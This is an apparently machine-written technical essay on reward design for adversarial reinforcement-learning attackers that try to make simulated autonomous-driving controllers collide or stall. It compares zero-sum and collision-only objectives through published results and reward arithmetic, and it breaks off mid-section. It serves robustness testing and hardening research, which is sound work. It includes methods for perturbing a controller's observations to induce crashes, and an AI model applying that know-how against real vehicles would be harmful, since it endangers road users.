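# Zero-sum and general-sum objectives for attackers that seek collisions in autonomous driving

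## The controller, the attacker and the two kinds of objective

A learned driving controller is a program trained, mostly in a simulator, to set a car's speed and often its steering. It may drive well in ordinary traffic but fail badly in situations that were rare in its training. Engineers therefore train a second program, the attacker, to make the controller fail. They use the attacker to find out where the controller fails (testing) and to train it to fail less often (hardening).

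The attacker, like the controller, learns from a reward that someone has to design. A zero-sum objective rewards the attacker by the amount the controller loses. A general-sum objective rewards it for something its designer has chosen separately, typically a collision. The two objectives differ mainly because the controller can lose reward without crashing, by driving slowly, braking hard or drifting out of its lane. Most of the difficulties in this subject arise from this difference.

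### How a driving controller learns

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step the controller receives an observation (its own speed and heading, say, and the positions of nearby cars), outputs an action such as an acceleration, and receives a number, the reward. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, set out the usual formal model, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

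G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a crash thirty steps ahead still counts for about 74 per cent of a crash now, so looking ahead raises the return. The controller's policy, π, is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in practice it is a neural network. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected return. Three algorithms for doing this recur in the driving literature, PPO, SAC and TD3. They adjust the network in different ways, but in all three the reward is the only standard of good driving.

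So the reward has to include everything its designer cares about. If it only penalized collisions, a car that never left its parking space would get the maximum reward. For driving, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car.

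It is also hard to work out which actions in a drive deserve credit, because much of the drive's value becomes clear only at its end. Designers therefore use reward shaping, which adds rewards along the way, such as a bonus for staying near the lane centre. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. They think most designers should avoid it, because a reward should measure outcomes and leave the method to the learner. Li and colleagues accept the theoretical objection but report that shaping still helps in practice, though with side effects. For example, a controller rewarded for lane keeping and safety may follow a slow car indefinitely.

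Most designers then give each term a weight and add them up. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to keep or change lanes on a three-lane road with this reward:

r = 0.5 r_speed + 0.5 r_heading + 0.1 r_acceleration + 0.2 r_steering + 1.0 r_lane

The speed term rises from −1 to 1 as the car goes faster. The heading term is −1 if the car points more than 45 degrees away from the road's direction. To account for comfort, acceleration and steering each carry a penalty that grows with the size of the command. The lane term reaches 3 when the car is within five centimetres of the target lane's centre. Leaving the road gives a reward of −5 and ends the episode. This simulation has no other traffic, so leaving the road stands in for a collision.

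Recent work still uses weighted sums of this kind. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties, speed control and distance from the lane centre among the most common terms. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) combines safety, rule-keeping, progress and comfort, with a small penalty per time step to discourage stalling. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) show how much the weights matter. They draw the collision weight at random for each simulated driver and give each driver its value. Some drivers avoid collisions above all else, and others largely ignore them.

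*CaRL* (2025) is one exception to the long sum of reward terms. It multiplies the share of the route that the car completes in each step by penalty factors, and ends the episode after a serious infraction, with a further deduction for collisions and running red lights. Even with this reward, the car can lose out by making too little progress as well as by crashing.

### What the attacker can touch

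Most attackers in this literature alter what the controller observes, disturb how the car carries out the controller's commands, or drive another vehicle.

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses an attacker that gives the controller false observations. The test case, run in the traffic simulator SUMO, is an unprotected left turn, where no signal holds back oncoming traffic. The controller observes its own speed and heading and the relative distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles. At each step the attacker receives the true observation o and picks an acceleration, between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s², for the car to carry out. A search procedure then takes fifty small steps to look for a change δ that makes the controller output something close to that acceleration when it receives o + δ. No component of δ may exceed the perturbation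 bound ε, which is set to 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05. The search follows the gradient of the controller's own network, so it needs access to the network's internals, which a developer testing the controller has but an outside intruder usually wouldn't.

In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, a later paper from much the same team, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) also let the attacker decide at each step whether to interfere. Its attack budget allows five interventions in an episode of at most thirty steps.

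When the attacker disturbs the car's response, the controller receives true information and outputs a sensible command, but the car does something slightly different. In the lane-changing simulation, Ma and colleagues let the attacker add up to 20 per cent of the maximum command, or 0.6 m/s² of acceleration and 4 degrees of steering. They meant the disturbance to represent the gap between a simulator and a real vehicle. The wheels of their test car did not follow steering commands perfectly, although the simulator modelled them as doing so.

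An attacker that drives another vehicle makes the traffic hostile but leaves the controlled car's sensors and steering intact. Fan and colleagues class manipulation of surrounding vehicles as a physical attack, a type they consider expensive to stage and sensitive to conditions. A simulator removes most of that expense, but another problem arises because the attacker can cause crashes that the controller cannot prevent, for example by swerving across its path from half a metre away.

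Attackers can also use means other than these three. Wei and colleagues mention an earlier attacker that changed the friction and bumps of the road. An attacker's means and its reward are separate choices, so one can pair any of these means with either kind of objective.

### The game and its rewards

With two learners in one environment, the natural model is a two-player Markov game, which extends the decision process above by a second set of actions and a second reward:

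(S, A, A_adv, P, r, r_adv, γ)

S is again the set of states. A and A_adv are the actions open to the controller and the attacker. In state s the controller takes action a, the attacker takes action a_adv, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, a_adv). The controller then receives r and the attacker r_adv. Each has its own expected return:

J = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]  and  J_adv = E[Σ γᵗ r_advₜ]

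Training the controller raises J and training the attacker raises J_adv. Both returns depend on both policies, so the two learning problems are coupled and form a game. For attacks on observations, Fan and colleagues add separate sets for clean and altered observations, because the controller then acts on o + δ.

The game is zero-sum if r_adv = −r at every step, which gives J_adv = −J. The designer then doesn't have to choose a separate reward for the attacker, which is surely part of the appeal. The zero-sum form also brings minimax guarantees that other games lack. In a general-sum game, the designer chooses r_adv separately. The simplest choice is the collision-only reward, which is 1 when the controller's car collides and 0 otherwise.

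The reward in Fan and colleagues' left turn makes the difference easy to see. Their controller receives

r = v/v_max − c

where v is its speed, v_max is 15 m/s, and c is 1 in the event of a collision and 0 otherwise. Their attacker receives r_adv = c. A zero-sum attacker against the same controller would receive c − v/v_max, so it would gain from a collision and also from every bit of speed it took off the car, and it may therefore settle for a slow car. Fan and colleagues motivate their general-sum design partly by the comfort terms in driving rewards. Their own reward has no comfort term. One speed term is enough to pull the two objectives apart.

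In a general-sum game the players' rewards need not cancel, so the players can be anything from partners to enemies. When the car in the left turn collides, the controller loses a point and the collision-only attacker gains one, exactly as in a zero-sum game. The two no longer conflict over speed, because this attacker's reward does not depend on it. If anything, the collision-only attacker is more dangerous than a zero-sum attacker. Its return contains only collisions, discounted by how late they come. So if both attackers have the same powers and training finds the best possible policy for each, the zero-sum attacker cannot cause more collisions by this discounted measure.

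Ma and colleagues use an objective between the two kinds, r_adv = −r + r_c, where r_c is a bonus for keeping each disturbance below its maximum. They call this bonus cooperative and the game semi-competitive. The bonus encourages gentler disturbances while the controller is still weak, but the −r term still rewards the attacker for every loss the controller suffers.

### Where the zero-sum habit comes from

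The habit goes back to work on simulated robots. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted controllers that would still work in a world where friction or masses differed from those in the simulator. They treated such differences as extra forces on the robot, an idea from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that designs for the worst disturbance within a limit. They trained an attacker to apply these forces where they did most harm, for example to the foot of a one-legged hopping robot, instead of sampling them at random. The controller received a reward of r and the attacker −r.

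Training alternated between the two:

1. Hold the attacker's policy fixed, run episodes, and update the controller to raise its return. Repeat for a set number of rounds.
2. Hold the controller's policy fixed, run episodes, and update the attacker to raise its own return, again for a set number of rounds.
3. Go back to the first step, and continue until the policies settle or the planned iterations run out.

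The attacker has to keep learning because a controller that practises against a frozen attacker may learn to counter only that attacker's particular tricks.

The results were good but less uniform than the paper's summary of them. Without any disturbance, the best controller from this procedure beat the best conventionally trained one on two of five tasks (a return of 5,854 against 5,418 for a two-legged walker, and 5,444 against 5,093 for a running robot), tied on one and did slightly worse on two. The advantage was broader when Pinto and colleagues changed the robots' mass and the friction of the ground, which was the problem they had set out to solve.

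Pinto and colleagues describe their attacker as "rewarded only for the failure of the protagonist", meaning the controller. Strictly, the attacker's reward was the negative of the controller's (r_adv = −r). The two descriptions are nearly equivalent for a hopping robot, which stops collecting reward when it falls over. They differ substantially for a car, but driving research adopted the formula anyway. In 2026 Wei and colleagues still described most earlier work as zero-sum. Their own method keeps the alternating training loop of Pinto and colleagues but replaces the attacker's reward, which is possible because the loop does not require r_adv to equal −r.

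### Testing and hardening

Testing holds the controller fixed and looks for its failures. The result is a set of failures or a failure rate. To the attacker, a fixed controller is part of the environment, like the road surface, so the game becomes an ordinary single-learner problem. Pinto and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both run such a test after hardening, freezing the finished controller and training an attacker against it.

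Hardening also changes the controller, producing a new one. An attacker suited to testing may be poorly suited to hardening, and vice versa. If the attacker causes a crash in every episode, a tester learns a good deal, but a controller in training may never have the successful episodes it is supposed to learn from. Pinto and colleagues warn that an unreasonably strong attacker can always prevent the controller from doing its task.

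A badly chosen objective also causes different problems in testing and hardening. In a test, an attacker that slows the car instead of causing collisions leaves crashes undiscovered, and readers may mistake its low collision count for evidence of safety. In hardening, the controller trains on the wrong problem.

### Three measurements

Fan and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both report a success rate, a collision rate and the car's mean speed over an episode. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the car reaches its goal without a collision, and the collision rate is the share in which it collides. The two rates can add up to less than 100 per cent because some episodes end in a stall, where time runs out before the car reaches its goal or collides.

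Fan and colleagues tested two conventionally trained controllers against their collision-only attacker, and the results are a good reason to report all three outcomes. The stall column is the total minus the other two outcomes.

| Controller and condition | Success | Collision | Stall | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no attack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 13.05 m/s |
| PPO, ε = 0.05 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 13.67 m/s |
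| TD3, no attack | 74.4% | 22.3% | 3.3% | 13.04 m/s |
| TD3, ε = 0.03 | 3.4% | 45.3% | 51.4% | 8.20 m/s |

The two controllers have similarly low success rates under attack, but one crashes almost every time and the other mostly fails to arrive. The attack appears to improve PPO if mean speed is the only measure. The TD3 results need some caution, because the paper's text puts that controller's success rate without attack above 90 per cent, while its results table gives 74.4 per cent. Still, the stalls occurred under an attacker that earned nothing for them, so a stall does not prove that the attacker had a zero-sum objective.

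Mean speed also matters for controllers that never crash, because success rates alone can miss differences between them. In Wei and colleagues' tests without an attack, their hardened controller and an ordinary PPO controller both succeeded in every episode, but the hardened controller averaged 10.98 m/s and the PPO controller 12.97 m/s. Hardening had made the car about 15 per cent slower. Wei and colleagues defend this as caution that suits a safety-critical task, and they may be right.

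## Working out what a zero-sum attacker will do

A zero-sum attacker gains whatever the controller loses, so anyone who knows the controller's reward can predict much of what the attacker will do before training it. They can list the ways an episode could end, add up the controller's reward for each, and look for the lowest total. If a stall has the lowest total, a zero-sum attacker that can cause stalls has the most to gain from learning to cause them.

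### A reward for speed

The left-turn reward of Fan and colleagues, r = v/15 − c, is a simple first case because it has only two terms. Suppose that the car cruises at 13 m/s and, if undisturbed, completes the crossing in 20 steps. Suppose also that an episode ends when the car arrives, when it crashes or after 30 steps, and ignore discounting for now. The speed is close to what Fan and colleagues measured without an attack, but the crossing time and the ending at a crash are assumptions. In the one attacked episode that they plot step by step, the crashes came around steps 15 to 20. The totals below are calculated from the published reward and are not results from the paper.

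| What happens | Calculation | Controller's return | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing disturbs the car | 20 × 13/15 | 17.3 | 0 |
| The car crashes at step 15 | 15 × 13/15 − 1 | 12.0 | 5.3 |
| The attacker holds the car to 5 m/s | 30 × 5/15 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| The attacker stops the car after two steps | 2 × 13/15 | 1.7 | 15.6 |

A zero-sum attacker will stop the car if it can. Stopping the car gains the attacker almost three times as much as the crash does, and even holding the car to 5 m/s gains it more than the crash.

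With the same figures and a collision penalty of C, a crash at step 15 gives the controller a return of 13 − C, and stopping after two steps gives it 1.7. The crash is therefore worse for the controller only if C exceeds a break-even value of about 11.3. The published penalty is 1, less than a tenth of that. The break-even value depends on when the crash happens and how completely the attacker can stop the car. It rises to 15.6 for a crash at step 20, when the car has already collected nearly all its reward, and falls to 3 if the attacker can only hold the car to 5 m/s.

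Adding up speeds over equal time steps gives a distance, so apart from the collision penalty, this return measures how far the car gets. If a step lasts one second, the crossing is 260 metres long and returns 260/15 = 17.3 whether the car drives it at 13 m/s or at 10 m/s. A slower car gives the attacker a higher reward at each step but takes more steps, and the two effects cancel over the whole crossing. Slowing the car helps the attacker only if the car then runs out of time, which happens when its average speed drops below 260/30, or about 8.7 m/s. Under this reward, a zero-sum attacker therefore has no reason to settle for making the car a little slow, although this is a common worry. It has to shorten the distance the car travels by making it stall or crash, and a stall shortens it more.

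Discounting makes little difference. With γ = 0.99, which Fan and colleagues use in training, the four returns become 15.8, 11.3, 8.7 and 1.7, in the same order as before, and the break-even penalty rises to about 12. Because the reward arrives later, slowing the car to 10 m/s now gains the attacker a little, about 0.45.

The attacker would do even better if the car stopped abruptly and another vehicle ran into it from behind at step 3, since the controller's return would then be about 0.7. A zero-sum attacker may therefore cause some crashes while bringing the car to a stall, although these would reveal little about how the controller handles the turn itself.

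### A reward for lane position

The lane-changing reward of Ma and colleagues gives a less clear-cut result. Its largest term is 3 points when the car is within five centimetres of the target lane's centre and 1 − d/3 outside that band, where d is the distance from the centre in metres. An episode lasts ten seconds, or 200 steps of 0.05 seconds, unless the car leaves the road, which ends it with a reward of −5. The calculation that follows, again arithmetic on a published reward, assumes that the car is already in its target lane and ignores the smaller terms for speed, heading and comfort.

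If the attacker holds the car ten centimetres off centre, the lane term drops from 3 to 0.97. The controller loses 2.03 at every step, or about 407 over the episode. If the attacker instead forces the car off the road at step k, the controller loses the 3 points it would have earned at each remaining step and pays the penalty as well:

loss ≈ 3(200 − k) + 5

At step 20 this is 545, more than the loss from the small offset, but at step 100 it is only 305. The two losses are equal at about step 66, or 3.3 seconds into the drive. An attacker gains more from throwing the car off the road if it can do so before then. Otherwise it would do better to nudge the car ten centimetres to the side and keep it there. Including the speed term at its maximum would move the crossover to about step 85.

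A passenger would not notice a ten-centimetre offset in a three-metre lane, but it greatly reduces the car's reward, which drops by two points once the offset passes five centimetres. Drifting further, to a full metre, reduces the reward by only another 0.3 per step. The attacker can therefore get most of what it can gain from the car's position with an offset just over five centimetres.

A smoother lane term would remove this incentive without any change to the collision penalty. If the term fell linearly from 3 at the centre to 0 at three metres, the ten-centimetre offset would lose 20 points over the whole episode, and leaving the road at any time before step 195 would lose more. Designers who want a zero-sum attacker to seek crashes should probably check the reward for abrupt drops like this one before they change the collision penalty.

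### The general condition

Both examples follow one rule. Let C be the collision penalty and R the reward that the controller would still have collected after the moment of the crash. Let L be the reward it loses through the milder failure. The attacker will not always succeed, so let p_crash and p_mild be the chances that an attempt at each kind of failure works, and assume that a failed attempt costs the controller nothing. A zero-sum attacker gains more from crashes if

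p_crash × (C + R) > p_mild × L

and the break-even penalty is

C* = L × (p_mild / p_crash) − R

In the left turn, L is 15.6 and R is 4.3, which gives 11.3 when both kinds of attempt are equally likely to work.

R is easy to overlook because it isn't in the reward function. It comes from the simulator's rule that a crash ends the episode. In the left turn, R is more than four times the published collision penalty. In the lane-changing task, a car that leaves the road at step 20 loses 540 points of future reward, compared with an official penalty of 5. If the simulator let the car drive on after a crash, R would be zero, and a crash would lower the controller's reward only through the penalty. R can also be negative. Some reward functions deduct points for every step on the road, and if those deductions outweigh what the controller gains, an early crash avoids some of them.

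A prediction based on the reward alone can be wrong, because the attacker's best choice also depends on how likely each kind of attack is to succeed. With the published penalty of 1, the left-turn attacker gains more from crashes only if they succeed more than about 2.9 times as often as stalls. The collision-only attack crashed the PPO controller in 99 per cent of episodes, but a zero-sum attacker would still gain more from stalls if it could cause them in over 34 per cent. It is unknown whether it could, since a controller that is easy to trick into accelerating, as PPO was, may be hard to trick into braking. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, the controller can steer five times as hard as the attacker, so a competent controller should be able to stay on the road, but it would find it much harder to stay within five centimetres of the centre.

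An attack budget can also make a zero-sum attacker more likely to seek a crash. Wei and colleagues use the same reward in the same left turn but allow the attacker only five interventions per episode. Suppose that a step lasts one second, that the attacker brakes the car at the full 7.6 m/s², and that the controller accelerates just as hard once the interference stops. Five interventions in a row would then delay the car by about five steps. It has ten to spare, so it would still arrive and, without discounting, lose no reward. The zero-sum attacker would have to cause a crash to reduce the car's reward. A car that has stopped may have to wait for another gap in the traffic, which could use up the remaining steps. Even so, Wei and colleagues' objection that zero-sum attackers tend towards harmless failures looks weaker for their budgeted attack than for one that acts at every step.

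A trained attacker may also miss the failure that the break-even condition shows is worth more to it. Making the car brake changes a speed-based reward immediately, whereas the attacker gains from a crash only after a run of well-timed interference. An attacker that learns by trial and error may find the stall first and keep causing it, even when the collision penalty is well above break-even.

### Raising the collision penalty

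The obvious remedy is to raise the collision penalty until a crash is the attacker's best option. With C = 20, a crash at step 15 gives a return of −7, far below that of any stall. Designers already treat this penalty as adjustable. For example, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) includes an adjustable constant in the driving reward that sets how undesirable a collision is.

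In testing, the controller is fixed, so the designer can raise the collision penalty in the attacker's reward without affecting how the car drives. Strictly speaking, the game is then no longer zero-sum, since the controller trained on the lower penalty. *Quantitative Representation of Scenario Difficulty for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses an attacker reward along these lines. It keeps a term for reducing the tested car's speed, adds one for raising the risk of collision, and multiplies actual collisions by a factor of 200. A designer willing to change the reward this much might consider dropping the speed term.

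Hardening is more difficult, because a zero-sum game requires the controller to train on the higher penalty too. Consider a controller that can either cross the junction or stop short of it after ten steps and wait there until time runs out. Waiting returns 10 × 13/15, or 8.7. Crossing returns 17.3 if all goes well and 13 − C if the car crashes at step 15. If q is the chance of a crash, crossing is the better choice as long as

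q < 8.7 / (4.3 + C)

| Collision penalty C | Crossing pays if the crash risk is below |
|---|---|
| 1 (published) | any risk, even certainty |
| 12 | 53% |
| 50 | 16% |
| 200 | 4% |

The first row shows that, under the published reward, a guaranteed crash returns 12 and waiting returns 8.7, so the controller does better by crashing than by waiting out the episode at the junction. This is a flaw in the reward whatever the attacker does, and it suggests that the collision penalty should be raised anyway. A collision penalty of 12, just above break-even, would not make the car overly cautious, since it would still accept a 50% chance of crashing.

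The remedy works less well as the controller becomes harder to crash, because p_crash falls and the break-even penalty rises. Suppose that the attacker can always stall the car but can make it crash in only 5 per cent of attempts. The break-even penalty is then about 308, and at that penalty the controller should refuse to cross if the risk of a crash exceeds 2.8 per cent. Since the risk is 5 per cent, the controller would learn to stop at the junction and stay there.

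This result does not depend on the choice of one in twenty. Because the two players rank all outcomes in opposite orders, a zero-sum attacker whose attempts to stall the car always succeed will turn to crashes only once a crossing under attack is worth less to the controller than coming to a halt after two steps. By then the controller would do better to drive up to the junction and wait. For this reward, a penalty high enough to make the attacker seek crashes also keeps the car from crossing while the attacker is active. Giving the attacker a separate reward avoids this problem, because the designer can then set the controller's penalty according to how cautiously the car should drive.

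There is some evidence that a high collision penalty makes a car too cautious, though it doesn't come from an experiment that varied the penalty. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a reward can teach a car to avoid collisions and still leave it "too conservative" if nothing encourages speed, and therefore adds a reward for driving fast. Leaving out the speed reward is the extreme case, in which safety completely outweighs speed. Excessive caution can also arise without a high penalty. Ma and colleagues found over-conservative driving after zero-sum training with a penalty of only 5, and Wei and colleagues' collision-only attacker also produced a slower car.

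### What trained attackers have done

So far, the case against zero-sum attackers in driving is an argument about incentives. Fan and colleagues cite a paper on robots to support the claim that such attackers settle for minor failures. In that paper, *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe an attack that steers a controller towards a behaviour chosen by a person. They argue that the usual aim of lowering the controller's reward is too generic for safety testing. Their example is a robot that collects coins near a bomb. An attacker that minimizes the robot's return will lead it away from the coins, but its objective gives it no particular reason to lead the robot into the bomb.

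The illustration is fair, but it leaves out the effect of a collision penalty, which matters for driving. The robot's stated objective is to collect coins. If its reward contains no penalty for the bomb, the attacker gains from an explosion only because it stops the robot from collecting more coins. Most driving rewards do penalize collisions. Whether the attacker then seeks collisions depends on the quantities in the general condition, which can't be determined from the illustration.

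The attack starts with someone judging which of two short robot recordings is closer to the desired behaviour, though in the experiments a script with access to the true reward does this. A reward model learns from many such judgements, and a separate policy learns to carry out the behaviour. The attacker then makes small changes to the victim's observations, within a bound ε, so that the victim's actions match those of this policy. Another component gives more weight to the most important moments.

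Bai and colleagues tested the attack on simulated robot arms, with eight tasks in each of two settings. In the first, the attacker had to make the arm move objects to the wrong place. In the second, it had to make the arm do the opposite of what it had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it. Averaged over the eight tasks, the attack succeeded in about 85 per cent of episodes in the first setting and 91 per cent in the second. The best competing attack, SA-RL with access to the true reward for the target behaviour, averaged 63 per cent in the first and 24 per cent in the second.

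These results do not test the claim for which Fan and colleagues cite them. In its original form, SA-RL trains on the negative of the victim's reward, but for this comparison Bai and colleagues replaced that with a reward for the target behaviour, either learned from the judgements or taken directly from the task. This was a reasonable way to compare attack methods on equal terms, but it meant that every trained attacker pursued the target behaviour. None simply minimized the victim's return, so the results cannot show what an attacker with that objective would do.

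They do show that rewarding an attacker for the intended outcome, such as a collision, does not guarantee that it learns how to cause that outcome. SA-RL had an exact reward for the behaviour it was supposed to cause, and in the second setting it still failed about three times out of four. Bai and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the situations that the attacker sees during training and those that the desired behaviour would lead to.

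Research on zero-sum attackers in driving does not fill the gap. Fan and colleagues list two earlier methods as zero-sum and not aimed at the worst outcomes: He and colleagues' method for highway on-ramps (2023) and Wang and colleagues' method for lane changes (2025). Fan and colleagues classified the attackers' objectives but did not measure how either attacker behaves.

An attacker's preferences can be hard to infer from published collision counts. In a related method, described in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, He, Huang and Lv (2024) train an attacker with two aims. It disturbs how the traffic situation develops to minimize the controller's expected return, and it alters the controller's observations to change its choice of action as much as possible, whatever the consequences. They formulate this as a zero-sum game, but they also give the controller a safety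 mask, a set of rules that blocks acceleration when the car ahead is too close and blocks lane changes into gaps that are too small. They report a drastic fall in collisions. Because the mask prevents the attacker from causing many crashes, however, we can't tell from a low count which failures it would otherwise have chosen.

The most direct evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who trained zero-sum attackers on a driving task. These attackers tended to apply the largest disturbance available at every step, and the controllers overfitted to it. This crude behaviour fits an objective that rewards the attacker for any loss to the controller. But Ma and colleagues do not report how much of the attackers' gain came from small offsets and how much from cars leaving the road, so their reported results cannot test the arithmetic on their reward.

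Two other driving studies make the question harder to settle, although neither used a zero-sum attacker. In *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)* (2020), the attacker drives a second car and earns a reward for hitting the first. When the reward lacked certain other terms, including a penalty for straying from its track, the attacker learned to circle in the road at top speed and block the other car's route. This caused plenty of the collisions it was rewarded for, even though it resembled the stall that critics of zero-sum attackers have in mind. The objection to it was that the crashes were too similar to make good training data.

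*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares a collision-focused attacker with one whose reward concerns steering off the road and has no collision term. The paper's stated aim is to show that the second attacker is more effective. If this holds more widely, an attacker can be dangerous without being rewarded for crashes, and its reward is less closely tied to the outcomes it causes than the reward arithmetic suggests.

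None of these papers trains a zero-sum attacker and a collision-only attacker with equal powers against the same fixed driving controller and then counts the crashes and stalls. Wei and colleagues repeat the argument against zero-sum objectives but do not run that comparison either. The experiment would be small, because the left-turn simulation already exists and only the attacker's reward would have to change, from c to c − v/15. Repeating the run with collision penalties of 1, 5, 12 and 20 in the attacker's reward would also test the break-even prediction. If the arithmetic is right and the attacker can stall the car about as easily as crash it, stalls should outnumber crashes at 1 and 5, and crashes should become more common than stalls somewhere around 12.

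## Writing a reward for collisions and near misses

Rewarding only collisions gives the attacker no reason to make the drive slow or uncomfortable. However, crashes may be so rare at first that the attacker has little to learn from, and the reward treats all collisions alike, regardless of who caused them or how severe they were. Designers add terms to correct these problems, but an added term can also let the attacker earn reward without causing the crashes the designers want to find.

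### Rewarding collisions and nothing else

In *Less is More* (2024), Fan, Lei and colleagues used the collision-only reward in the same left turn, with the same driving reward of v/15 − c. They rejected r_adv = −r because it might redirect the attacker towards slowing the car.

Their results indicate how strong that incentive would have been. Without an attack, the controller trained with SAC never crashed and had an average return of 27.3 at 13.2 m/s. That return corresponds to roughly 30 steps, the maximum length of an episode, so the car had no spare time to make up for a delay. Holding the car to 10 m/s throughout would have lowered its return by about 6. The collisions that the attacker caused lowered it by about 13, because they ended the drive early, and stopping the car after two steps would have lowered it by about 25. A zero-sum attacker would therefore have gained most from stopping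 the car, and would also have been rewarded for every small slowdown.

The attacker in *Less is More* sees the controller's observation, the action the controller is about to take and how many interventions the attacker has left. At each step it decides whether to interfere and which acceleration to induce. If it interferes, a gradient search alters the controller's observation to induce that acceleration. Fan and colleagues trained such attackers against four fixed controllers, three from standard algorithms and one from FNI-RL, a method designed for safer driving. The table gives the share of 100 test episodes that ended in a collision when the attacker used the more thorough of two search procedures.

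| Controller | No attack | Random interference at every step | Learned attack at every step | Learned attack at a few steps | Forced actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 39% | 95% | 96% | 100% |
| SAC | 0% | 39% | 79% | 98% | 100% |
| TD3 | 20% | 73% | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 38% | 97% | 89% | 94% |

In the last column, the attacker directly overrides the controller's command. Fan and colleagues included this as an ideal case, although the attack at every step did better than this override on two controllers.

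None of these attackers trained on −r, so the table does not compare a collision-only objective with a zero-sum one. The learned attackers differ in how often and by what means they interfere. Random interference, the closest to an attack without a purpose, caused many crashes, but the learned attack that intervenes at a few steps caused 1.2 to 2.5 times as many with roughly a tenth of the interventions. Random interference also slowed the PPO car from 13.1 to 11.5 m/s, while the learned attacks left it slightly faster than before.

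Collision rates also depend on traffic density, so a rate measured at one density is a poor guide to the rate at another. The attack at a few steps caused the controllers to crash in 64 to 84 per cent of episodes in lighter traffic and 88 to 98 per cent in heavier traffic.

### Learning from a rare reward

A collision-only attacker receives at most one reward in an episode that ends at the first crash, and it has to work out which of its earlier actions deserve credit. In PPO, the algorithm that most of these attackers use, a second network called the critic helps with this. It estimates V(s), the return that the attacker can expect from state s onwards. Under a collision-only reward, V(s) is the chance of a crash, discounted by how far off the crash is. The algorithm then judges each action roughly by

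δ = r_adv + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose an action raises V from 0.05 to 0.40. Then δ is about 0.35, and training makes the action more likely even if the crash is still several steps away. Before the first crash, however, the critic has been trained only on rewards of zero, so its estimates carry no information about danger and can't usefully guide the attacker's choice of action. If random behaviour causes a crash once in 1,000 episodes on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 episodes will pass without one.

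How much this matters depends on the scenario. In the left turn, random interference caused crashes in 38 to 76 per cent of episodes across both search procedures, so crashes were common. This probably helps explain why *Less is More* could train its attackers for only 12,000 steps, or about 400 full-length episodes.

Following another car on a motorway is a harder case. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, trained attackers to drive the car in front of the controller. Against the original controller, the attackers took an average of 245 episodes of up to five minutes each to cause the first collision, even though their reward rose as the gap closed. With a collision-only reward, they would have had nothing to guide them until the first crash, which would probably have taken longer.

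Limiting interventions makes exploration harder. *Less is More* tested limits of five to ten interventions against the FNI-RL controller. Attackers limited to five caused collisions in 86 per cent of episodes and those limited to ten in 94 per cent, although both used only about three on average. Fan and colleagues think the higher limit let the attacker explore more during training. With 100 test episodes per limit, some of the difference may be due to chance.

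They also end a training episode once the attacker has used its last intervention. This removes the steps in which the attacker can no longer act, bringing actions and rewards closer together. But as published, the algorithm gives no reward for a crash that happens a few steps after the last intervention, so the attacker has an incentive to choose interventions that cause a crash immediately over ones that take time to work.

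Another approach is to guide the attacker with examples of successful attacks. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, collected 250,000 examples from attackers trained with the earlier method and trained a network to imitate them. A new attacker then learns from collisions as before but is penalized for departing from the network's behavior. The penalty shrinks as the attacker's return approaches the best possible, because the network is an imperfect imitator and a permanent penalty would limit the attacker's performance.

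They tested this on the left turn and on a merge from a slip road, with four interventions per episode and five training runs for each case. The figures below are average collision rates with the spread between runs.

| Controller and task | Collision reward alone | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 54.7% ± 9.7 | 63.7% ± 10.3 |
| SAC, left turn | 72.3% ± 12.9 | 81.2% ± 3.9 |
| TD3, left turn | 39.2% ± 22.9 | 80.5% ± 0.6 |
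| PPO, merge | 82.5% ± 0.6 | 82.5% ± 3.1 |
| SAC, merge | 69.8% ± 4.0 | 70.3% ± 2.5 |
| TD3, merge | 65.5% ± 3.3 | 56.0% ± 5.9 |

The demonstrations helped in the left turn but not in the merge, and about four fifths of the total improvement comes from the TD3 left turn. Two simpler ways of using the demonstrations did almost as well there, at 80 and 78 per cent, so the shrinking penalty seems to matter less than having examples. The spread of 22.9 points without demonstrations is perhaps more useful to a tester, because it means an unlucky training run may keep an attacker from finding crashes even when the controller is easy to crash.

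### Which collisions should count

An attacker rewarded only for collisions can earn reward by doing nothing, because it is rewarded even for crashes it did not cause. In *Less is More*, the TD3 controller crashed in 20 per cent of episodes without any attack, and the PPO controller crashed in 32 per cent without any attack in lighter traffic.

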